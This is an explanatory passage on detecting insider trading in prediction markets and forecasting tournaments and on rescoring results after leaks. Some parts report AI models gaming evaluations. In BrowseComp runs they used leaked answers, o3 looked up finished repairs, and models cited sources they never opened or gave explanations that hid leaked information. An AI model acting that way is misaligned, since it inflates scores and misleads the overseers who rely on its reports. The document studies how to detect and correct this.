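Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, raised the same problem in Business Insider's *'Informed' traders on Polymarket netted $143 million in 'anomalous' profit since 2024* (2026). He objected that the ranking gives a winning bet more weight than a losing bet of the same type. Most of the 20 highest-ranked trades were bets on the 2024 US election, and it is hard to see what an insider could have known about that. An account whose gains closely matched those in an Israeli criminal case ranked only 3,662nd,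 so an investigator working down the list would have to review thousands of other trades first.

Mitts says he and Ofir kept the election bets so that nobody could accuse them of adjusting the method to get a particular result. They use the word "informed" rather than "insider", and count traders who built their own county-by-county election models as informed. Mitts calls the analysis "just a statistical screen". Mitts and Ofir first described the $143 million as almost certainly a lower bound but, according to Macey and Enriques, no longer present it as a lower bound on insider profits.

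A trader whose profits are unlikely to be luck may still not be an insider. One trader made $316,346 from five bets on pardons by President Biden. In NPR's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026), Mitts put the odds of this happening by chance at "virtually zero", but added that the trader could have had the information without being an insider.

### Flipping the direction of trades

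The finance researchers Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung examined each account's whole record. According to Nechepurenko, their sign-randomisation test keeps an account's events, prices, bet sizes and timing fixed, and randomly chooses whether it bought or sold in each event. They repeat this 10,000 times and classify the account as skilled if its real profit is higher than in at least 95% of the random versions.

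About 3.14% of 1.72 million accounts passed the test. That share alone doesn't show skill, because up to 5% of people who are only guessing can pass. Better evidence is that when the researchers split the events at random into two sets, 44% of the accounts that passed on the first set also passed on the second.

However, flipping trades doesn't fully correct for prices. Suppose someone without special knowledge buys ten favourites at 90 cents, each with a true 90% chance of winning. The buyer has a 35% chance of winning all ten. If all ten win, any flip would reduce the profit, so only one random version in 1,024 would do as well, and the test would classify the buyer as skilled. People who habitually buy favourites could pass twice this way, so part of the 44% may reflect trading style.

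The test also can't detect an insider who trades on a single event. A random version of one winning bet wins half the time, so the result is never unusual. The researchers therefore used a separate rule for such accounts, which identified the 1,950 suspected insiders. Each had opened an account within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, and stopped trading afterwards. Each had also traded at least $1,000 and gained at least $1,000.

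A revision in June 2026 used different criteria and flagged 967 accounts, according to Macey and Enriques. They cite the lower figure as evidence that insider trading is rare, but the drop also shows how much the count depends on the criteria.

The original rule caught an account whose profit was within about a dollar of the figure in the Maduro indictment. But the researchers used that case to motivate the rule, so catching it is a weak test. Nechepurenko lists innocent people who would also fit the rule, including newcomers who bet once during a big news event and traders who open a new wallet for each event to protect their privacy. The researchers haven't reported what share of the flagged accounts belonged to insiders.

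A useful check is to count the accounts that lost but otherwise fit the rule. Sethi's *Guessing Games* describes an account opened on 14 January 2026 that spent over $40,000 betting that the United States would strike Iran that day. The strike didn't happen, the account lost everything, and few people noticed.

That trader may still have been an insider who knew of a planned strike but not of its postponement. Sethi also suggests that someone might imitate an insider. Other traders would copy the bets and push up the price, and the imitator would profit by betting the other way from a second wallet.

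### Long shots on military action

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) compares types of market instead of starting with individual accounts. It defines a long shot as a wallet's purchases of at least $2,500 within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of 66,425 such bets, 14% won, compared with 25% of those in political markets and 52% of those in military ones.

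Prices don't easily explain the military figure, since bets at or below the 35-cent limit should win at most 35% of the time. But there were far fewer independent events than bets. In the markets on a US strike on Iran in June 2025, wallets placed 19 winning long shots across three deadlines, and all 19 depended on the same strike. A few surprising military operations could therefore raise the overall rate a lot.

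The group also looked for wallets that won at least 90% of their long-shot bets. These made up 11% of wallets in markets such as elections, where few people can know the result early, and 18% in markets that depend on institutions such as armies and central banks. The gap suggests inside knowledge, but a wallet that wins its only long shot also counts, so any difference in how many bets people place would affect the comparison.

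The group's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026) used a narrower profile. It classified 556 of 12,355 wallets as "Orcas", which bet on very few topics and won at least 75% of their long shots. If one winning long shot is enough to qualify, many Orcas could have been lucky. For example, if 4,000 of the wallets had placed one long shot each and 14% had won, 560 would have perfect records.

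The 152 wallets labeled Orcas in military markets won 97.2% of the time on average, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*. That average is high partly because wallets with a win rate below 75% had already been excluded. The order of trades is more informative. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that Orcas consistently bet first around major military events, and larger traders and bots followed. An investigator should therefore expect some well-timed accounts to belong to people who merely copied a suspicious trade.

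### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Suppose 1% of 10,000 accounts belong to insiders, and a screen catches 60% of the insiders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 100 | 60 |
| Others | 9,900 | 198 |
| All | 10,000 | 258 |

Only 60 of the 258 flagged accounts (23%) belong to insiders. The screen is quite accurate, but most of the accounts it flags are innocent because innocent accounts outnumber insiders by 99 to one.

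On a whole platform, insiders are probably much rarer. If 1,000 of 1.72 million accounts belonged to insiders, the same screen would flag about 600 of them along with 34,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would belong to insiders. Checking the biggest winners first may not help, because Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades and concluded that insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' performance.

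A second, independent kind of evidence helps far more. Suppose the organiser compares the 258 names with a lab's access list. If half of the flagged insiders are on the list but only 1% of the other flagged people are, 30 insiders and about two others remain, so each remaining account has a 94% chance of belonging to an insider. A second trading signal usually adds much less, because large bets, large profits and new accounts tend to occur together.

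This comparison requires the traders' names. On Polymarket, the trail of payments often ends at a company that holds money for thousands of customers, and only an authority with subpoena power can find out which customer made the payment.

### Platforms without money

On a forecasting platform without betting, the organiser can look at when people changed their forecasts, what else they have forecast, and where they work, but has no stakes or profits to examine.

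A forecast that changes from 70% to 99% the day after a lab finishes its test deserves a closer look, especially if the forecaster normally makes changes of five points. The organiser should pick out large changes before checking whether they were right, because otherwise the selection will be biased towards winners, as it is when accounts are screened by profit.

Repeated good timing is stronger evidence of a leak than a single well-timed change. Suppose a tournament has five questions about a lab's results, each open for 40 days, and the lab knows each result for 10 of those days before publishing it. If an entrant makes one large change on each question, the probability that all five fall in those 10-day periods by chance is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Among 500 such entrants, an average of about 0.5 would do this by chance. Public clues also tend to appear shortly before a release, so the organiser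 should compare the entrant's timing with that of other people who forecast the same questions.

An account's history can suggest that it traded on a leak without proving it. Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that a search of accounts with a good record on OpenAI launch dates found at least one that traded only on OpenAI events. An employee might do that, but so might a customer or journalist who follows the company closely.

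Knowing where an account holder works is more useful, provided the organiser checks what that person could see. Thousands of people may work at a lab while only 30 can open the results file. Mitts argues that employers' compliance rules are the most effective way to deal with insider trading. An organiser who asks a lab to check its access log should share only the names and times that the lab needs.

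### Search logs and stated reasoning

If an entrant is an AI, the organiser can examine the prompts, searches and pages behind its forecast. The organiser may find in the log that the model opened a draft announcement two hours before publication, or that the person running the model typed the answer into the prompt. Because of this second possibility, the organiser needs the full prompts as well as the searches.

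The organiser can rerun a model's forecast without the suspect page, which is impossible with a person. If the forecast averages 96% over ten runs with the page and 64% over ten without it, the page probably changed the forecast. Several runs are necessary because a model's answers vary from run to run. The test also requires the same version of the model and saved copies of the other pages, since a new search may find the published result.

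The model's explanation is weaker evidence. Backtests by Li and colleagues showed that an entrant may have used leaked information even when the explanation shows no sign of it. A model can also cite a source it never opened, so a suspicious explanation doesn't prove a leak. The organiser should check each stated source against the log.

Entrants who keep their own logs could edit them after a complaint. To prevent this, the organiser can require a hash of the log with every forecast, as with a sealed forecast.

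### What the evidence can justify

| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One well-timed bet or forecast | Save the records and ask how the person reached it |
| Good timing on several unrelated events, rare among comparable accounts | Open a formal review and ask about the person's employer and contacts |
| Access log showing that the person opened the result before forecasting | Withhold any prize during the review; disqualify if the rules exclude everyone with access |
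| Message, admission or search log showing that the person or model used the result | Disqualify if the rules forbid its use |

Macey and Enriques emphasise that trading data alone can't show whether someone breached a duty. That is another reason for a tournament to exclude everyone with access to a result, because proving that someone opened a file is much easier than proving that they used it in a forecast.

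When an entrant is an AI, the organiser also has to judge the forecast separately from the conduct of the person who ran the model. If the model found a leaked page during an ordinary search, its forecast is no longer evidence of skill, but its operator may have done nothing wrong.

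## Correcting a result after a leak is found

Even after disqualifying an entrant, the organiser has to decide which forecasts count, recalculate everyone's results and explain the change, because the scores, prices and rankings are still distorted by the leak.

### The procedure

1. Save the records before telling anyone about the suspicion. The organiser needs every version of every forecast with its time, the market prices, the access logs and, for AI systems, the prompts, searches and retrieved pages. CAISI could look for leaked solutions in its old agent tests only because it had kept logs that it first collected for other purposes. Any prize money should stay where it is. In the first two insider cases it published, Kalshi froze both accounts before either trader had withdrawn a profit.
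2. Date the earliest possible leak. This is the first moment at which anyone could have passed the answer on, which may be weeks before the organiser noticed. In the example of the unpublished benchmark score, it is noon on 2 June, when the test run ended. If the date is uncertain, the organiser should use the earliest plausible one.
3. Find out who or what had access. For people, this means comparing the entrants with the access list. For AI systems, it means searching the logs of every system that had the same tools, including those that scored badly.
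4. Apply the remedy that the rules prescribe for this kind of leak.
5. Rescore every entrant, because removing one forecaster changes everyone else's Peer scores and can change their prizes.
6. Publish the old scores, the new scores and the reason for the change.

### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | What it assumes | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discard late forecasts | The organiser knows when the leak began | Entrants who updated honestly after that moment |
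| Void the question | Nobody's score on it is worth keeping | Entrants who forecast it well without the leak |
| Remove an entrant | The organiser has the right person, and nobody copied them | The entrant, if innocent |
| Rerun with the source blocked | The block removes the leak and nothing else | Systems that used the source legitimately |
| Report an adjusted score | The estimate of the honest score is sound | Whichever side the estimate is wrong about |

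Kalshi combined two of these remedies after the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It had a market on whether he would be out of office, but its rules were meant to stop anyone from profiting from a death. According to DL News, Kalshi reimbursed traders who had bought after he died. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* reports that it settled the other trades at 39.5 cents, the price when the market closed, and refunded all fees. Someone who had bought Yes at 20 cents made 19.5 cents instead of the 80 they expected. Writing a rule beforehand does little to prevent complaints if entrants never noticed it. Kalshi's chief executive said that the rules had never changed but that the company should have presented them better.

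A simpler correction is to void the question. When Metaculus annuls a question or resolves it as ambiguous, nobody gets a score. It did this with a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question's writer hadn't known that the feature already existed when the question opened. Anyone who had seen the feature could have entered a near-certain forecast on the first day.

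Metaculus normally annuls a question when the outcome is clear but the wording isn't, or when events overturn one of the question's assumptions. Annulled questions include one on when an AI program would forecast better than humans on Metaculus, and another on whether laws would require, before 2025, that human-like AI systems disclose that they are AI. The 213 forecasters on the disclosure question lost whatever scores they would have earned. Metaculus can also re-resolve a question if it finds that the recorded answer was wrong, which is the better correction when that is the only error and the forecasts are sound.

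Markets void a result by refunding traders, and the traders who were right lose the most. Kalshi settled some contracts on American football teams' win totals incorrectly and at first returned only what the holders had paid, according to *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*. Someone who had correctly bought at 30 cents would have got back 30 cents instead of $1. Kalshi later paid these holders the difference.

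Voiding can also remove a question from one side of a comparison. Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, where she danced onstage. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds. Anyone comparing the two platforms' accuracy should drop the question for both.

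### Fines, bans and the traders on the other side

In its first two published cases, Kalshi suspended the MrBeast video editor for two years and fined him $20,397.58, and banned the candidate for governor of California for five years and fined him $2,246.36 (Fortune, 2026). The fines were about five times the editor's stake and ten times the candidate's. Kalshi said it would donate the money to a non-profit that educates consumers about derivatives, so the fines did not compensate traders who had lost to either man.

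The case of George Santos, a former US congressman, involved larger sums. In its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), Kalshi found reasonable cause to believe that he had traded in February on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. It also found that he had made public statements, some of them false or misleading, to move the price. He made $17,839.57. Kalshi suspended him permanently and fined him $71,356, about four times his profit. It announced the ban on 31 August, six months after the trades (Scripps News' *Kalshi bans ex-Congressman George Santos for life, alleging insider trading* (2026)). Kalshi has said it will work to reimburse affected traders if it recovers any money (Hong's *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (2026)).

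None of this corrects the price record. A researcher who uses Kalshi's prices from that market as forecasts would still be using prices that Kalshi found Santos had manipulated. Researchers have to exclude such markets themselves, and can do so only if the exchange names the markets.

Polymarket's terms describe trades as final. By 24 April 2026, the day after the Maduro indictment became public, the platform had announced no refunds for the four markets involved, according to Money (2026). It had also announced none for two markets on the temperature in Paris, where a man allegedly used a heating device to alter the readings at Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket does sometimes give refunds when a market's rules were faulty or changed after launch.

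The CFTC has asked a court to make Van Dyke repay everyone whose losses his alleged trades caused. O'Boyle (2026) explains in *After DOJ Charged First Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* that these people are difficult to identify. They may be known only by their wallets, and some traders gained. Prosecutors say that he also bet on a US invasion of Venezuela, and the people on the other side of those trades won because Polymarket eventually decided that the raid didn't count as an invasion.

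A banned entrant may also challenge the ban. A Virginia candidate and lawyer has sued Kalshi after it banned him for trading on his own campaign (Law360's *'FBoy Island' Star-Turned-Va. Candidate Sues Over Kalshi Fine*). A tournament organiser should expect appeals and hold back prizes until the appeal deadline has passed.

### Rerunning a test at Anthropic

For AI systems, the organiser can often repeat the test without the leak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records three such corrections, which the company made after improving its cheating-detection software.

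| Test | Extra cases found | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 3 | Revised the score | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 3 | Marked all three wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran the questions; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

The two BrowseComp scores fell by the same amount, although Anthropic found almost four times as many cases in the test with several agents. If Anthropic had marked all 11 affected answers in that test wrong, the score would have dropped to about 85.9%. Marking an answer wrong assumes that the model would have failed without the leak, but it succeeded in eight of the 11 reruns.

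Rerunning only the answers that were marked correct introduces its own bias, because it can lower the score but never raise it. Some of the three failures may have been bad luck. An organiser can estimate this effect by rerunning a similar group of correct answers that nobody suspects of being affected by the leak and counting how many fail.

Blocking only the leak is also hard. CAISI gave agents internet access in its software repair tests so that they could install the programs they needed. Removing that access would have stopped o3 from looking up finished repairs, but it would also have made honest attempts fail.

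These corrections were tiny, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the old and new figures with the reasons. But it rechecked only its best single-agent setting on BrowseComp, so that score is no longer strictly comparable with those for the other settings. Comparisons between companies have the same problem, because a developer that searches hard for leaks will report a lower score than an equally good rival that doesn't. Leaderboard operators should therefore apply the same detector to every entrant.

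### How the remedy can decide the winner

Suppose AI systems A and B answer the same 200 questions. A has a Brier score of 0.150 and B has 0.152. The organiser then learns that A's operators could have seen the answers to eight of the questions. On those eight, A averaged 0.01 and B averaged 0.20.

Over all 200 questions, A's squared errors add up to 30.0 and B's to 30.4. The eight questions contribute 0.08 to A's total and 1.6 to B's. On the other 192, the scores are

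A: (30.0 − 0.08) / 192 = 0.156

B: (30.4 − 1.6) / 192 = 0.150

and B takes the lead. A loses eight almost perfect answers, while B loses eight that it found harder than the rest.

Instead of voiding the eight questions, the organiser could score both systems on the forecasts they made before the leak. Suppose those forecasts scored an average of 0.05 for A and 0.21 for B. The organiser could also treat A as having answered 50% to all eight, which gives it a score of 0.25 on each.

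| Treatment of the eight questions | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them unchanged | 0.1500 | 0.1520 | A |
| Void them for both | 0.1558 | 0.1500 | B |
| Use both systems' forecasts from before the leak | 0.1516 | 0.1524 | A |
| Score A as if it had answered 50% | 0.1596 | 0.1520 | B |

People could defend different remedies for a leak in good faith, so an organiser who has already seen the scores can pick the winner by choosing the remedy. Even an honest organiser can't prove they didn't do this. The organiser therefore has to set the rule before the first question opens. It should state what counts as a leak, which questions or forecasts a leak affects, which remedy follows and who decides.

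Kalshi keeps more discretion and says its penalties depend on the case. This discretion is reasonable for punishing a trader, since offences differ, but not for deciding a ranking.

The person who decides which questions are suspect should not know the scores. Metaculus names individuals in advance to resolve some of its most important questions, and a tournament could appoint someone to rule on leaks in the same way. Metaculus also requires stronger evidence from people who first complain about a question's wording after the question has closed, which discourages forecasters who did badly from searching for a technicality. A similar rule for leaks would need an exception for evidence that nobody could have had earlier, because secret leaks are usually discovered late.

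### Why the suspect questions can't be the ones A got right

It would be unfair to drop questions because A did suspiciously well on them. Suppose A and B are equally good, have identical totals and had no leaks. Their scores on any one question still differ by luck. If these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the eight questions on which A did best relative to B will show an average gap of about 0.21, which is larger than the gap of 0.19 in the example. Dropping them would put A behind by 0.009, even though A and B are equally good.

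The organiser should instead void every question whose answer was accessible through the leak. Suppose the leaked file contained the answers to 20 questions, including the eight. On the other 12, A averaged 0.30 and B averaged 0.15. Voiding all 20 gives A a score of 0.146 and B a score of 0.150, so A wins again. A's poor results on the 12 are also evidence that its operators didn't use the file, which an organiser who dropped only the eight would have ignored.

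Removing leaked questions, even when they are selected fairly, can distort forecasts if one answer is more likely to leak than the other, as shown earlier for questions that close at the first leak. If only a handful of questions are removed, this distortion is usually a smaller problem than leaving the leaked answers in.

### Reporting a range

If only the eight answers leaked, the organiser can estimate the range of scores A might have had without the leak. If A would still have scored 0.01 on those questions, its overall score remains 0.150. If it would have done no better than answering 50% every time, its overall score is 0.160. B's score is 0.152 in both cases, so the result lies between a lead of 0.002 for A and a lead of 0.008 for B.

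A and B would tie if A had averaged 0.06 on the eight questions without the leak, since (30.4 − 29.92) / 8 = 0.06. With the invented 0.05, A would stay just ahead. An average as low as 0.06 seems unlikely, because A averaged 0.156 on the other questions and B found these eight harder than usual. B is therefore more likely to have had the better score without the leak, though A's forecasts from before the leak, if the organiser has them, are better evidence than this guess.

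Chance affects this comparison more than the leak does. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.007, so neither A's original lead nor B's new one is good evidence of greater skill. The rule still determines who wins the tournament's prize, but a reader choosing between the systems should treat them as tied. When a leak affects too many questions to list individually, a leakage-adjusted score with its interval serves the same purpose.

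### A model disclosure statement

The details are invented, apart from the figures of the example with eight leaked answers.

> On 14 June the organisers learned that a shared folder contained the answers to eight of the tournament's 200 questions. The operators of System A could open the folder from 2 June. They deny opening it, and the access log does not show whether they did. The organisers checked the other entrants in the same way and found that none had access. Rule 7, published before the first question opened, voids every question whose answer an entrant could have seen before the close. A reviewer who had not seen the scores identified the eight questions, and the organisers voided them for all entrants. System A's Brier score changed from 0.150 to 0.156 and System B's from 0.152 to 0.150, so System B now ranks first. With all 200 questions counted, System A's score without the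 leak would probably have been between 0.150 and 0.160, against 0.152 for System B. The difference between the systems could be due to chance. The organisers have published the list of voided questions, all forecasts with their times, and both sets of scores. Entrants can appeal until 30 June, and the organisers will pay no prizes before then.
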